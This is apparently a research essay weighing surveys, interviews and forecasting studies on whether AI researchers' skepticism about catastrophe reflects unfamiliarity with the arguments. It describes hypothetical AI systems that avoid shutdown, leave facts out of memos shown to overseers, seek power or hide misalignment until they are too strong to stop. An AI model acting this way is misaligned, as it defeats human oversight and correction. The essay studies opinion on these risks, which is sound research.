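Gates emailed people who had submitted papers in 2021 to NeurIPS or ICML, two leading machine-learning conferences. According to the project's website, *Interviews*, Gates picked 92 of the 97 interviewees at random and found the other five through recommendations. *Transcripts of interviews with AI researchers* describes paid conversations of 40 to 60 minutes on Zoom.

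The invitation mentioned the benefits and risks of AI but not AI safety, so it shouldn't have appealed mainly to people who already cared about safety. But few people replied, and Gates thought this had skewed the sample toward friendly people, who may also be more likely to agree with an interviewer.

Gates started with open questions about AI and the world in 50 years, then asked whether and when AI would be able to do every current human job. After that came two arguments, both about an imaginary AI that runs a company:

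1. Its owners tell it to maximize profit without exploiting people or causing side effects. Researchers struggle to turn wishes like these into mathematics that a system can optimize, so a highly intelligent system won't do exactly what its designers intended, and this is dangerous.
2. The AI notices that its plans fail when people switch it off. Nobody gave it a survival instinct, but it now has a reason to stay on, and it might leave awkward facts out of the memo that people read before approving its plans.

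Of the 97 researchers, 73 thought that AI able to do every job would eventually arrive. Fifty-five said the alignment argument was valid, while 40 disagreed or gave some other answer. On the argument about avoiding shutdown, 55 agreed and 36 disagreed.

These counts favor the arguments because they include anyone who called an argument valid at any point in the conversation. At least 18 of the 55 who accepted the alignment argument also called it invalid at some point. One person sorted most of the answers into categories, and nobody checked all of that work. Someone can also call an argument valid without expecting a catastrophe, and the main questions didn't cover how likely participants thought one was.

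### The objections that kept coming up

In *Draft quantitative analysis of interviews with 97 AI researchers*, Maheen Shermohammed and Gates list the most common reasons for doubt. Researchers who thought human-level AI would never arrive mostly said they couldn't see current progress leading to it. Some of them didn't know how far AI had already come. The interviews took place months before ChatGPT was released, and the objection looks much weaker now. Not all of these researchers were firm at the time either, since nine of the 30 who said "never" also gave an estimated date in the same conversation.

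Objections to the alignment argument were more varied. Some researchers expected people to solve the problem in the normal course of developing AI, or to catch dangerous behavior by testing systems before release. Others said that perfect alignment wasn't necessary, or that humans have alignment problems too. Seventeen were more worried about people misusing AI. The usual replies to the shutdown argument were that designers wouldn't choose an objective that gave a system an incentive to avoid being shut down, and that humans or other AIs would supervise it.

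Most of these replies engage with the argument. Someone who relies on testing, for example, understands that an untested system might be dangerous but disagrees about whether testing will work. The reply about objectives is harder to interpret. Someone who answers "we won't program it to want that" may have missed that, under instrumental convergence, the incentive arises without anyone programming it in. Or they may have meant that designers could penalize resistance to shutdown, which is a reasonable proposal even if it proves difficult.

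About 76% of the researchers had heard of AI safety and 41% had heard of AI alignment. In *Predicting research interest in AI alignment*, Gates reports that those who had were somewhat more likely to accept the arguments. About 64% of the people who knew the term "AI alignment" accepted the alignment argument, compared with about 53% of those who didn't. This is only slight evidence that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity, though knowing the term is a poor measure of knowing the arguments.

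The evidence that skepticism reflects bias is no stronger. Researchers in industry, who presumably have more money at stake, were only slightly more likely than academics to reject the arguments. The difference could easily be due to chance, and only about a fifth of the sample worked purely in industry. Researchers at higher-ranked universities were more likely to accept both arguments, which counts against the view that only people who don't understand AI worry about it. But Shermohammed and Gates calculated hundreds of correlations, so some were bound to look strong by chance.

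### Whether the conversations had a lasting effect

Gates asked 58 of the researchers whether they had changed their minds about anything during the interview, and 24 (41%) said yes. The share for the whole group is probably lower, because Gates tended not to ask people who seemed frustrated or unlikely to have changed their minds.

The follow-up is better evidence. Five to six months later, Gates emailed 86 of the researchers and 82 replied. Of these, 42 said the interview had a lasting effect on their beliefs, and 12 said it had led them to do something new in their work.

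Months later, about half of the participants reported a lasting effect. An hour of conversation seldom does that, but Gates didn't ask which way their beliefs had moved. Among researchers who had accepted the alignment argument, 45% reported a lasting effect, compared with about 60% of the others. The doubters may have come to take the argument more seriously, worked out why they disagreed with it, or started thinking about a subject that was new to them. There was no comparison group, so it is unclear how many would have changed their views during those months anyway.

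The 12 who did something new at work are also hard to explain, because none of them was among the 13 researchers who had told Gates they might be interested in alignment research.

Field later drew on these interviews to write the statements in a survey of AI experts, and the LEAP panel now collects experts' forecasts regularly. Neither project repeats Gates's method of explaining an argument to a researcher, hearing the objection, and coming back months later.

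### Which written arguments researchers liked

In *What AI Safety Materials Do ML Researchers Find Compelling?* (December 2022), Gates and Collin Burns also asked 28 researchers, chosen at random from authors at major machine-learning conferences, to rate written and recorded introductions to AI safety. The researchers rated each item from 1 to 7 on how much they liked it, how much they agreed with it, and how informative it was.

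The researchers most liked a series of blog posts by Jacob Steinhardt, followed by a talk by Gates and an article by Sam Bowman, another machine-learning researcher. They tended to dislike an article by Ajeya Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, and liked Carlsmith's work even less. Gates and Burns noted that people in the effective altruism movement generally admired both works. The researchers' usual complaints were that the materials were too philosophical or speculative, dwelt on fears of extinction, and lacked empirical evidence. They also wanted to hear from AI researchers.

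This could mean that good arguments fail when they come in an unfamiliar style, as Gates and Burns thought. But several readers pointed out that Steinhardt says little about alignment in the posts and makes no explicit claim about existential risk. The researchers may have preferred the posts because they contained less to disagree with. Another reader suspected that status mattered and suggested showing people the same texts with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status was probably important, though Gates's own talk did well without an AI researcher's name on it.

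The study shows that a skeptic can read the standard case for AI catastrophe and be unimpressed, but not whether the reasoning or the style caused that reaction. Participants also weren't asked whether the materials had changed their minds.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith's report, *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), makes it easier to locate a disagreement, because it divides the case into six premises and gives each a probability. Its definition of existential catastrophe comes from Toby Ord and covers the loss of humanity's long-term potential as well as extinction. The premises are, roughly:

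1. By 2070, it will be possible and affordable to build AI that beats the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science or strategy, and that makes plans and understands the world well enough to see how power would help them.
2. There will be strong incentives to build such systems.
3. It will be much harder to build ones that don't seek power in unintended ways than ones that do but still look attractive to use.
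4. Some of the systems in use will seek power in ways that cause more than $1 trillion of damage.
5. This will grow until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Each probability assumes that all the earlier premises are true. The fifth, for example, asks how likely a takeover is in a world where AI has already done $1 trillion of damage. Multiplying the six gives the probability that they are all true:

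0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 5%.

Carlsmith had raised his own estimate to above 10% by May 2022, but the comparison with the superforecasters uses these original figures.

The forecasting company Good Judgment recruited the superforecasters, and Open Philanthropy paid it $231,000 for the work. In September 2022, 21 of them read the report and answered the questions separately. Most also wrote reviews that are now public. The group then debated the questions with other superforecasters on a shared platform and gave final answers in May 2023. Carlsmith published the results that October in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*.

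Ten of the original 21 appear in the results as AI experts. The table gives first-round medians for these ten and for the other 11, alongside the whole group's final answers.

| Premise | Carlsmith | Superforecasters, final | AI experts, first round | Others, first round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Such AI is feasible by 2070 | 65% | 80% | 75% | 60% |
| 2. Strong incentives to build it | 80% | 90% | 89.5% | 82% |
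| 3. Alignment is much harder | 40% | 58% | 65% | 40% |
| 4. Failures cause over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 13.5% | 40% |
| 5. Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 13.5% | 10% |
| 6. This is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 20% | 95% |
| Overall estimate | 5% | 1% | 0.15% | 0.35% |

(The last figure leaves out three people who didn't give a single number.)

### Where the superforecasters disagreed with him

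The superforecasters were more pessimistic than Carlsmith on the first three premises. Multiplied together, their answers give a 42% chance that people will have the means and the incentive to build powerful AI and will find it hard to align, compared with 21% for his. On the last three premises, their answers multiply to 0.5% and his to 25%, so nearly all of the disagreement is about what happens after somebody deploys a dangerous system. The largest difference is on the fifth premise, which the superforecasters put at 5%. If Carlsmith adopted that figure and changed nothing else, his total would fall from 5% to about 0.6%.

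This is strong evidence against the simplest version of the claim that skeptics don't know the arguments. Someone who had never grasped why AI might be hard to align would give the third premise a low probability, but these skeptics gave it a higher probability than the report's author did. They could still have missed a later argument, such as the possibility that a misaligned AI would behave well until it was too powerful to stop. You have to read the reviews to find out why someone rejects a step, because the percentages only show which step it is.

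One person who reviewed the report separately from the superforecasters doubted the fifth premise, arguing that the world is already full of powerful agents with bad goals, including governments, and that competition between them keeps each in check. A concerned reader can reply that competition does this only while no agent becomes much stronger than the rest.

The AI experts' answers also fit poorly with the idea that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity. They were more worried about alignment than the other superforecasters, as that explanation would predict, but their overall estimate was lower. The difference may be chance, since there were only 10 people in one group and 11 in the other, and the experts' estimates ranged from zero to 15%, but it doesn't suggest that knowing more about AI made these forecasters more afraid of it.

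Two people can also give the same overall estimate but disagree sharply about the premises. David Wallace, a philosopher of physics, and an anonymous reviewer each put the probability of Carlsmith's catastrophe at about 2%. Wallace gave only a 10% chance that the kind of AI Carlsmith describes would be feasible by 2070, but if companies did build it and alignment was hard, he thought a failure causing $1 trillion in damage was 95% likely. The reviewer put those two probabilities at 90% and 10%. Rapid progress in AI should therefore raise Wallace's estimate much more than the reviewer's.

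The superforecasters are in much the same position as the anonymous reviewer. In 2023, Good Judgment's group gave human-level AI a 40% chance of arriving by 2070, and the Forecasting Research Institute's 2026 survey found superforecasters expecting it sooner. But the 2023 group already thought Carlsmith's first premise was 80% likely. Raising that to 100% would increase the product of their answers only from 0.21% to 0.26%, unless faster progress also made them doubt that people could contain the failures.

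Carlsmith hardly changed his estimate in response to the superforecasters' lower ones. He said that their written arguments hadn't persuaded him, that he didn't know how far to trust their record on such long-range questions, and that he had already expected thoughtful people to give lower numbers than his. He also thought the sixth premise was largely a question of ethics, on which forecasters have no special authority. But he accepted that if higher numbers would have made him more confident, lower ones had to make him somewhat less so. If a skeptic gave similar reasons for keeping an estimate, some people would call it motivated reasoning, but the reasons alone wouldn't establish that in either case.

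### Whether splitting the argument makes the risk look too small

Some people who are more worried than Carlsmith think his method produces estimates that are too low. One of them, commenting on the *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, suspected what critics call the multiple-stage fallacy. People are reluctant to call anything nearly certain, so the more steps they are given, the smaller the product gets. If six steps each deserve 99% but people give each one 90%, the total falls from 94% to 53%.

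People may also forget to assume that the earlier premises are true when judging later ones. One of the AI experts gave 7%, 5% and 6% for the last three premises, and 5% overall. The product of this expert's six answers is 0.007%, about 1/700 of the overall estimate. The expert was most likely giving the chance of reaching each stage from today, so multiplying the answers counted the same doubts several times. Another expert's answers multiply to 0.4%, compared with an overall estimate of 15%.

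Another objection, in an Alignment Newsletter summary, is that 5% is a lower bound because AI could cause a catastrophe without satisfying all six premises. In *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, the forecaster Eli Lifland argues that the report starts from what has to happen for catastrophe to occur, when it could have started from what has to happen for humanity to reach a state where catastrophe is very unlikely. The skeptics in the 2023 collaboration left a similar argument off their list, that survival requires many things to go right. Lifland's own estimate was 30%.

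Carlsmith replied in the discussion of his draft that leaving a claim whole can hide how many things must be true for it to hold. He also added an appendix that restates the argument with fewer premises, and in a form where readers estimate the probability that catastrophe won't happen. He is right that not splitting a claim has its own dangers. Reluctance to give extreme answers can also raise an overall estimate, because a forecaster who thinks a takeover is nearly impossible may still write down 5%.

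To check for the problem, the survey asked the superforecasters whether the product of their answers differed from the probability they would have given directly. The group's final median answers multiply to 0.2%, while its median overall estimate was 1%. This gap doesn't prove that individual products differed from direct estimates, because the median of everyone's products can differ from the product of everyone's medians even if each person multiplies correctly. In the first round the gap went the other way, with medians that multiplied to 0.9% and a median overall estimate of 0.3%.

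The superforecasters also gave a 6% chance of existential catastrophe from out-of-control AI by 2200 if human-level AI arrives by 2070. Combined with their 40% chance of its arriving by then, this comes to at least 2.4%, though over a much longer period. Asking one broad question may therefore have raised their estimates somewhat, but it can't explain why they were lower than the 5% Carlsmith got by multiplying the same six premises.

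## Surveys linking AI researchers' knowledge to their concern

If skeptics doubt AI catastrophe because they don't know the arguments for it, AI experts who know more about safety research should be more worried. Severin Field's 2025 survey of 111 experts found that they were slightly more worried. Other papers, such as *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), cite the survey as evidence that experts disagree partly because some have had less exposure to safety ideas.

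But seven AI safety researchers could account for most of the link between knowledge and concern, and the experts' views barely changed when they read warnings about AI. In larger surveys, researchers who have hardly thought about the subject still tend to put the risk at about 5%, far above the skeptics' estimates in the forecasting studies.

### Who knew the vocabulary

Field emailed 1,090 people, and about 10% took part. Most of those emailed had published at the NeurIPS conference, and the others included about 100 PhD students and about 20 LinkedIn contacts. The safety researchers mostly came from a Cambridge fellowship program that also funded the survey. Two-thirds of respondents were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% worked in AI safety.

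They rated their knowledge of four terms from machine learning and four from AI safety, on a scale from 0 ("never heard of it") to 4 ("know it well"). These are the results for the safety terms:

| Term | Had never heard of it, or had only heard of it | Knew a fair amount or knew it well |
|---|---|---|
| AI alignment problem | 33% | 47% |
| Scalable oversight | 58% | 23% |
| Instrumental convergence | 63% | 21% |
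| Coherent extrapolated volition | 77% | 8% |

Scalable oversight refers to ways of supervising AI systems as they become more capable than people. Coherent extrapolated volition is a proposal that AI should pursue what humanity would want if people were wiser and better informed.

In the survey, 21% of respondents knew instrumental convergence fairly well or better, and another 16% knew a little about it. The remaining 63% includes people who had heard the term but knew nothing more. The paper's abstract gives 21% as the share who had heard of it, which is too low.

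Respondents also rated nine statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree):

| Statement (shortened) | Agreed | Safety average | Academic average | Industry average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI is too far away to worry about | 42% | 1.86 | 3.18 | 2.93 |
| Some AIs may have welfare that matters | 57% | 4.29 | 3.29 | 3.21 |
| Existing methods can produce AGI | 27% | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
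| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 37% | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| Catastrophic risks are overstated | 43% | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |
| We can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 35% | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Self-preservation and control drives will emerge | 51% | 3.71 | 3.35 | 3.36 |
| Safety work often wastes time | 17% | 2.14 | 2.29 | 1.86 |
| Technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks | 77% | 4.71 | 3.95 | 3.71 |

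Respondents who knew more about instrumental convergence tended to agree less that catastrophic risks are overstated (correlation −0.23). Other answers showed the same pattern. For example, 15% of those who knew scalable oversight fairly well thought people could always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41% of the rest.

Someone can think the risks are overstated without being a skeptic. A person who puts the chance of catastrophe at 5% could easily think Yampolskiy's 99% is an overstatement. Of the respondents, 43% agreed that the risks are overstated and 77% agreed that researchers should be concerned about them, so at least a fifth must have agreed with both statements.

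### How seven people could produce the correlation

A correlation of −0.23 means that knowledge of the term accounts for about 5% (0.23 squared) of the variation in answers. If all 111 respondents answered both questions, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly −0.40 to −0.05, so the true correlation could be fairly strong or almost nonexistent.

The safety researchers make the result harder to interpret because they strongly disagreed that the risks are overstated and presumably knew the vocabulary from their work. There were probably only seven of them among the roughly 83 people whose answers are in the table, since all nine of their averages are multiples of one-seventh (1.57 is 11/7, for example).

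Suppose that knowing the term has nothing to do with concern, either among safety researchers or among everyone else. The two groups' different averages would still produce an overall correlation of

*r* = *p*(1 − *p*) × *d*₁ × *d*₂ / (*s*₁ × *s*₂),

where *p* is the share of safety researchers, *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the differences between the groups' averages for knowledge and belief, and *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations. The difference in belief was about −1.7 points, with a standard deviation of 1.19. For knowledge, assume that safety researchers averaged 3.5 and everyone else 1.1, with a standard deviation of 1.3, which fits the percentages for instrumental convergence. Then

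*r* = 0.084 × 0.916 × 2.4 × (−1.7) / (1.3 × 1.19) ≈ −0.20.

On these assumptions, seven people produce nearly all of the correlation, and there is almost no link among the other 76. If the safety researchers averaged only 3 for knowledge, they would still produce a correlation of about −0.16. This doesn't prove that the link is absent among ordinary AI researchers, but Field could check by recalculating the correlation without the seven. Gates had also found only a slight link in interviews with AI researchers.

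### Whether knowledge leads to concern or concern to knowledge

Even a strong correlation wouldn't show that learning about AI safety makes people worry, because people who already worry have more reason to learn about it.

In a hypothetical group of 100 researchers, 20 are worried about AI. Fifteen of the worried ones read up on safety research, as do ten of the other 80, and nobody's opinion changes. A survey would then find that 60% of those who know the vocabulary are worried, compared with 7% of those who don't. Readers could wrongly conclude from this gap that knowledge has a huge effect on concern.

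People can also pick up the vocabulary and the worry from the same people. Someone who joins a group of friends or a research program where most people fear AI will probably hear about instrumental convergence and may come to share the fear, whether or not the argument convinced them.

Field found that the most concerned respondents knew slightly less about machine learning than the others. A skeptic could use this to argue that people worry about AI because they don't understand how it works. Field attributes this to their focus on future systems rather than today's, which is a reasonable explanation. Skeptics who haven't studied the safety literature deserve an equally charitable interpretation.

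Respondents may also know an idea without knowing the term for it. Just over half agreed that advanced AIs would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which is roughly what instrumental convergence predicts, although most of them didn't know the term. Unfamiliarity with coherent extrapolated volition matters even less, because it is a proposal about what goals AI should have and not a step in the argument that AI could cause a catastrophe.

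Some written comments suggest unfamiliarity. When the survey asked for the top misconception about catastrophic risk, one respondent described AGI becoming conscious and trying to eliminate humans "like many movies". This person may have been rejecting an argument few safety researchers make. Another gave a more relevant objection, that intelligence and autonomy are separate and current language models have no objectives of their own.

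### A randomized test of reading

The survey also included an experiment that avoids the problem of reverse causation. It assigned each respondent at random to read one of four short passages, then asked for ratings of the nine statements again. Three of the passages were warnings:

- Stuart Russell, who wrote a leading AI textbook, on why a powerful AI might do what people ask for and not what they want.
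- Bill Joy, a computer scientist, on the dangers of new technologies, mostly other than AI.
- Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, with a vivid account of what AI could do in the near future.

The fourth, which served as a control, was a WIRED article about blocking malicious uses of AI. It didn't mention AGI or existential risk.

After reading, people were slightly more concerned on average, but the change was too small to distinguish from chance. They rated Russell's passage the most plausible and convincing, but its effect did not differ significantly from that of the others.

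This is weak evidence against the unfamiliarity diagnosis, because only 87 people got past this part of the survey, about 22 per passage. A comparison between two groups that small has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if it is about 0.85 standard deviations, which would be remarkably large for an excerpt that takes less than five minutes to read.

Field suggests that people may have been defensive, and that their resistance to such different passages is a sign of firm, coherent worldviews, one treating AI as a controllable tool and the other as an uncontrollable agent. This is plausible but fits badly with the paper's conclusion that skepticism may come more from unfamiliarity than from disagreement. If skeptics have a settled view of what AI is, and hearing the argument doesn't change it, they disagree with the argument.

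At least two readers were unmoved because they objected to projecting past trends into the future. One pointed out that the same method would predict transistors too small to be physically possible. AI has kept improving quickly since then, which weakens the objection but doesn't show that they had misunderstood what they read.

### What thousands of AI authors said

AI Impacts, a group that researches the future of AI, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, report the answers of 2,778 researchers in October 2023. The survey used several questions about disaster, partly to see how much the wording mattered:

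| What the question asked about | People who answered | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| The same, because humans can't control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
| An extremely bad long-run result, such as extinction, if machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

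The question about losing control covers only one of the ways that AI advances could cause extinction or disempowerment, so its median should be no higher than the general question's, but it was twice as high. Each person saw only one of the two questions, so no individual contradicted themselves, but mentioning a cause seems to have made the outcome sound more likely. The 2022 survey produced the same medians, 5% for the general question and 10% for the one about losing control.

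Respondents were even less consistent about timing. Their combined forecast gave machines a 50% chance of being able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but did not reach 50% for every *occupation* until 2116. Grace and colleagues warn that AI experts aren't known to have any special skill at forecasting. Other surveys found lower estimates of risk. In a 2019 survey of machine-learning researchers, which Grace and colleagues discuss in the 2025 journal version of their paper, the median probability given to an extremely bad outcome was 2%.

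### Researchers who had thought about it more

The 2023 survey asked how much thought people had given to the social effects of machines smarter than humans. Those who had thought about it "a lot" or "a great deal" gave a median probability of 9% for extinction or severe disempowerment, compared with 5% for those who had thought about it "a little" or "very little". Both groups gave a median of 5% for an extremely bad long-run result.

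The preprint also has a table that makes the difference look much bigger. In it, 71% of the people who had thought more gave an extremely bad result more than a 10% chance, compared with 34% of those who had thought less. The 71% can't be right, because it would put the group's median above 10%, and another table in the same appendix gives a median of 5%. Two entries were probably swapped. Swapping them back makes the comparison 41% to 34%, which fits the rest of the results.

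A gap of that size is consistent with a weak version of the claim that skepticism reflects unfamiliarity. It is also consistent with reverse causation, since Grace and colleagues say that people may think more about the subject because they are concerned. People can also think about AI without studying the arguments for catastrophe.

The researchers who had thought least about the risk, including some who couldn't remember ever considering it, still gave a median estimate of 5%. The superforecasters in the 2022 tournament discussed the arguments for months and ended at 0.38%. The questions differ, since the tournament asked only about extinction by 2100, and 5% may be what people say when they have no idea. But if ignorance were enough to make people skeptical, the researchers who had thought least should have given very low estimates, and most of them didn't.

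In the survey, 671 of these researchers were asked how far people's concerns about future risks from AI were due to misunderstandings of AI research, and 55% answered "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". The question didn't specify which people or which risks, so some respondents may have been thinking of the general public and not of safety researchers. The survey offers no more evidence for this explanation of concern than for the idea that skepticism comes from unfamiliarity.

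Grace and colleagues also gave some respondents a summary of Russell's argument that a powerful AI may follow its instructions too literally. Of those who read it, 54% called this a very important problem or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it was harder than other problems in AI. But they generally didn't think it was more valuable to work on today than other problems. As in Gates's interviews, many researchers accepted the argument once they heard it but didn't conclude, as safety researchers do, that the problem should be a priority now.

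Existing data may allow more detailed comparisons. In December 2024, AI Impacts published a reanalysis of the survey with new charts and open-source code. It also ran a new survey in 2024 but had not released the results by the end of October 2025.

### What researchers worry about without prompting

A University College London team asked more than 4,000 AI researchers in over 90 countries the open question "What worries you most about AI?" Karanam reports in *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that the team sorted 3,718 answers by hand.

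About 126 people, or 3.4% of the answers, named existential risk. Another 4.0% named alignment and control. The most common worries were malicious use (10.6%), misuse (9.9%), misinformation (8.8%) and jobs (7.1%). More people named hype (5.1%) than existential risk. Another 1.4% said nothing worried them.

Karanam correctly concludes that most AI researchers aren't preoccupied with the end of the world, but that doesn't make them skeptics. Someone who gives extinction a 5% chance could name misinformation as their biggest worry, because misinformation is already happening and extinction probably won't happen. The AI Impacts respondents gave extinction a median chance of 5%, and 86% of them thought the spread of false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other possible problem they rated.

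The answers also can't show whether respondents were unfamiliar with the case for catastrophe, because a researcher who has never heard it and one who has studied and rejected it could both write "misinformation". The survey does make it seem unlikely that extinction is most researchers' main concern.

### Whether people in industry are less worried

If money and career interests make people skeptical, researchers who work for AI companies should be less worried than academics. Field's industry respondents agreed more than academics that catastrophic risks are overstated, by 0.30 points on the five-point scale. But there were only 14 of them, so the standard error of the difference is about 0.36, and the gap could easily be due to chance. Industry respondents were also less likely than academics to say that safety work wastes time, the statement that people who wanted to build AI without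 interference would have most reason to support.

The larger surveys found no sign of such a bias. Grace and colleagues report a median estimate of a 5% chance of human extinction or severe disempowerment among researchers in both industry and academia. In the University College London survey, the share naming existential risk was about the same in both groups.

This counts against the simplest version of the claim that bias explains skepticism, though it doesn't rule out subtler ones. Medians can hide differences when many people choose round numbers like 5%. Academics also have a stake in AI, since their grants, reputations and future jobs may depend on it. A better test would compare people by how much money they would lose if governments slowed AI down, but none of these surveys asked about that.

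### Funding, framing and the people who didn't answer

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* collects several criticisms of the AI Impacts survey, including one about AI Impacts' funding. Open Philanthropy and other funders connected with effective altruism have paid for the group's work, and some have also supported campaigns about existential risk from AI.

Katja Grace, who leads the survey, replied that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction. In AI Impacts' 2025 *FAQ*, she adds that funding for this kind of work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any particular funder. Much of the money went to paying respondents about $50 each, which makes little sense if the goal is a biased sample. The funders probably influenced which questions the survey asked, but that is different from influencing the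 answers.

Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, criticized the survey's questions, telling Scientific American that many are written from the viewpoint of people who expect doom and that some require respondents to assume machines will eventually outperform people at everything. Tim van Erven, a machine-learning researcher who took part and later regretted it, complained that the questions about extinction don't specify how it would happen.

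Dietterich's point about assumptions applies to the question about an extremely bad long-run result, but not to the ones about "future AI advances", which don't ask respondents to assume that such machines will exist and whose medians are no lower. Van Erven's complaint is harder to answer. People who have no particular mechanism in mind may be reporting vague unease, and the higher median for the question that mentioned one suggests that their estimates weren't firm. Grace replied that someone should run at least one survey to find out whether AI researchers take the danger seriously.

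The results could still be skewed if concerned people were more likely to respond. About 15% of the invited researchers took part. AI Impacts puts the response rate for the University College London survey at 4%, and says its organizers chose whom to invite by a process that isn't transparent. Grace's invitation described the subject only as the future of AI progress, and 95% of those who began the survey finished it, so few people can have quit over the later questions. The 5% median also holds among people who had barely thought about the subject, who are unlikely to have joined out of alarm.

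These are good replies, but they leave some doubt because small differences in who takes part can shift the median. In the 2023 survey, 58% of respondents gave an extremely bad result at least a 5% chance. If people with that view were 1.4 times as likely to respond as everyone else, the true share would be about 50%, and any stronger bias would pull the median below 5%. Differences of that size do occur, since women responded at only about two-thirds of the average rate. Even with a bias of that size, close to half of AI researchers would hold the view.

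*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports on an extreme case of self-selection, the audience at a Harvard event about AI risk. Their median answer to a version of Grace's extinction question was between 40% and 60%, and their initial estimates had no clear link with their familiarity with the subject.

Non-response could also create a false link between knowledge and concern. Dietterich read the questions before he declined, and other researchers who know the debate well but dislike its terms may do the same. Suppose a survey goes to 100 researchers who know the arguments and 100 who don't, and half of each group is worried. If half of the informed skeptics refuse to answer and everyone else responds, 67% of the informed respondents will be worried, compared with 50% of the uninformed. Knowledge would appear to increase concern only because some informed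 skeptics didn't respond.

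## Experiments that showed members of the public the arguments

Surveys can't easily show whether learning about AI safety makes people worry. A more direct test is to show people an argument for catastrophe and see whether their estimates change. When researchers do this with members of the public, concern usually rises, at least in the first few minutes after reading. But in one set of polls, concern fell when people also read objections, and respondents rated an irrelevant argument about music as highly as the serious ones. This makes it hard to tell how much of the change is persuasion, and even harder to tell what it implies about skeptics who have known the arguments for years.

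### AI Impacts' polls

In 2024, AI Impacts, the group behind the large surveys of AI researchers, polled about 570 Americans in four rounds, 500 of them in the main one. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the project as small and casual, without careful error checking. Each participant estimated the probability that very advanced AI, if humanity developed it, would cause human extinction or substantial disempowerment. They then read one of eleven short arguments, rated how compelling it was from 1 to 5, and estimated the probability again.

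The arguments were only a few lines long. One argument in AI Impacts' *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* is that people dominate other animals because they are better at thinking and coordinating, and that AI will be like a new species that is even better at both, so it will dominate people. A counterargument listed below it is that elephants are much more intelligent than beetles but haven't obviously dominated them.

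In the main round, people read the arguments without counterarguments. Twenty percent raised their estimates, 15% lowered them and 65% kept them the same. The average rise was about 1.3 percentage points. Estimates were already high, with a mean of 24% and a median of 11%. If those who changed their estimates had been equally likely to raise or lower them, a split at least this uneven would have happened about 7% of the time. The polls therefore leave some doubt about whether the arguments raised concern at all.

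Adding counterarguments reversed the result. Of the 40 people who saw them, 21 lowered their estimates, seven raised them and 12 didn't change them. Many of those who became less worried also said they had found the argument fairly compelling, which confused AI Impacts until it noticed that they had read the counterarguments too. The counterarguments are the obvious explanation for the reversal, but AI Impacts compared different rounds and didn't assign people to the two versions at random, so something else could have contributed.

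One reader said that, as a human, they were embarrassed by how dramatically the counterarguments changed the results. They suggested showing a reply after each counterargument, but admitted that this might reverse the result again. If it did, the measured effect of an argument would depend largely on where in the debate the researchers stopped. Informed skeptics have usually heard at least one round of objections, so the 40 people who saw both sides may resemble them more than the 500 who saw only one. However, those 40 people read only a few lines on each side and had only a few minutes to think.

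### Whether the polls measured persuasion

One of the eleven arguments was a decoy. AI Impacts introduced it, like the others, as an argument that AI might threaten humanity, but its only claim was that AI might contribute substantially to music production. Respondents rated it the third most compelling. Each argument's average rating was between 2 and 3 out of 5.

The ratings evidently didn't measure how well an argument supported the conclusion that AI is dangerous. Some people may have rated whether the claim was true, and it is quite believable that AI will make a lot of music. Others may have been polite or may not have read very carefully.

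Changes in people's estimates were a somewhat better measure, since only two arguments did less than the music one to raise them. But if AI Impacts divided the main round evenly, only about 45 people saw each argument. With so few people, the share who moved up minus the share who moved down has a standard error of about 9 points. That difference averaged only 5 points across all the arguments, so the ranking could easily change if AI Impacts ran the poll again. The 1.3-point rise also includes any change that followed the music argument, which would have to be subtracted to isolate the effect of the real arguments.

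Some people also changed their answers for reasons unrelated to what they had read. Those who used a slider changed their estimates more in both directions, probably because it is hard to hit the same number twice. Those who chose among buttons changed their answers about as often as those who typed a number, although a single button could cover 5% to 25%. Buttons also produced lower starting estimates, much as a change of answer format did in the 2022 tournament's public survey. One respondent rated an argument 4 out of 5 for how compelling it was, cut their estimate from 26% to zero, and explained that most people expect AI to be good for the future.

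The 15% who became less worried give a rough idea of how large this noise could be. If they all changed their answers at random, about as many people would have become more worried at random, and only the remaining 5%, or 25 people out of 500, would have been persuaded. Some of the 15% may have had real reasons to change, in which case there was less noise and more persuasion in both directions.

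The argument from expert opinion was the least effective at raising estimates of the risk. This surprised AI Impacts, because people so often use that argument in public to justify concern. A reader pointed out that the argument gave 5% as an example of how likely experts think extinction is. The median respondent had already said 11%, so a typical respondent who trusted the experts had good reason to lower their estimate. A test of whether people respond sensibly to information should not count that as a failure to persuade.

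How researchers ask about a change also matters. *Effective AI Outreach* describes a pilot experiment in which participants spent an average of three minutes with material on catastrophic risks from AI, and 79% then reported that they were more concerned. That is about four times the share who raised their estimates in AI Impacts' main round. The materials were different, so part of the gap may be real. But people can easily say that something has made them more concerned, particularly when they can see that this was its purpose. Giving one number before and another after takes a bit more commitment.

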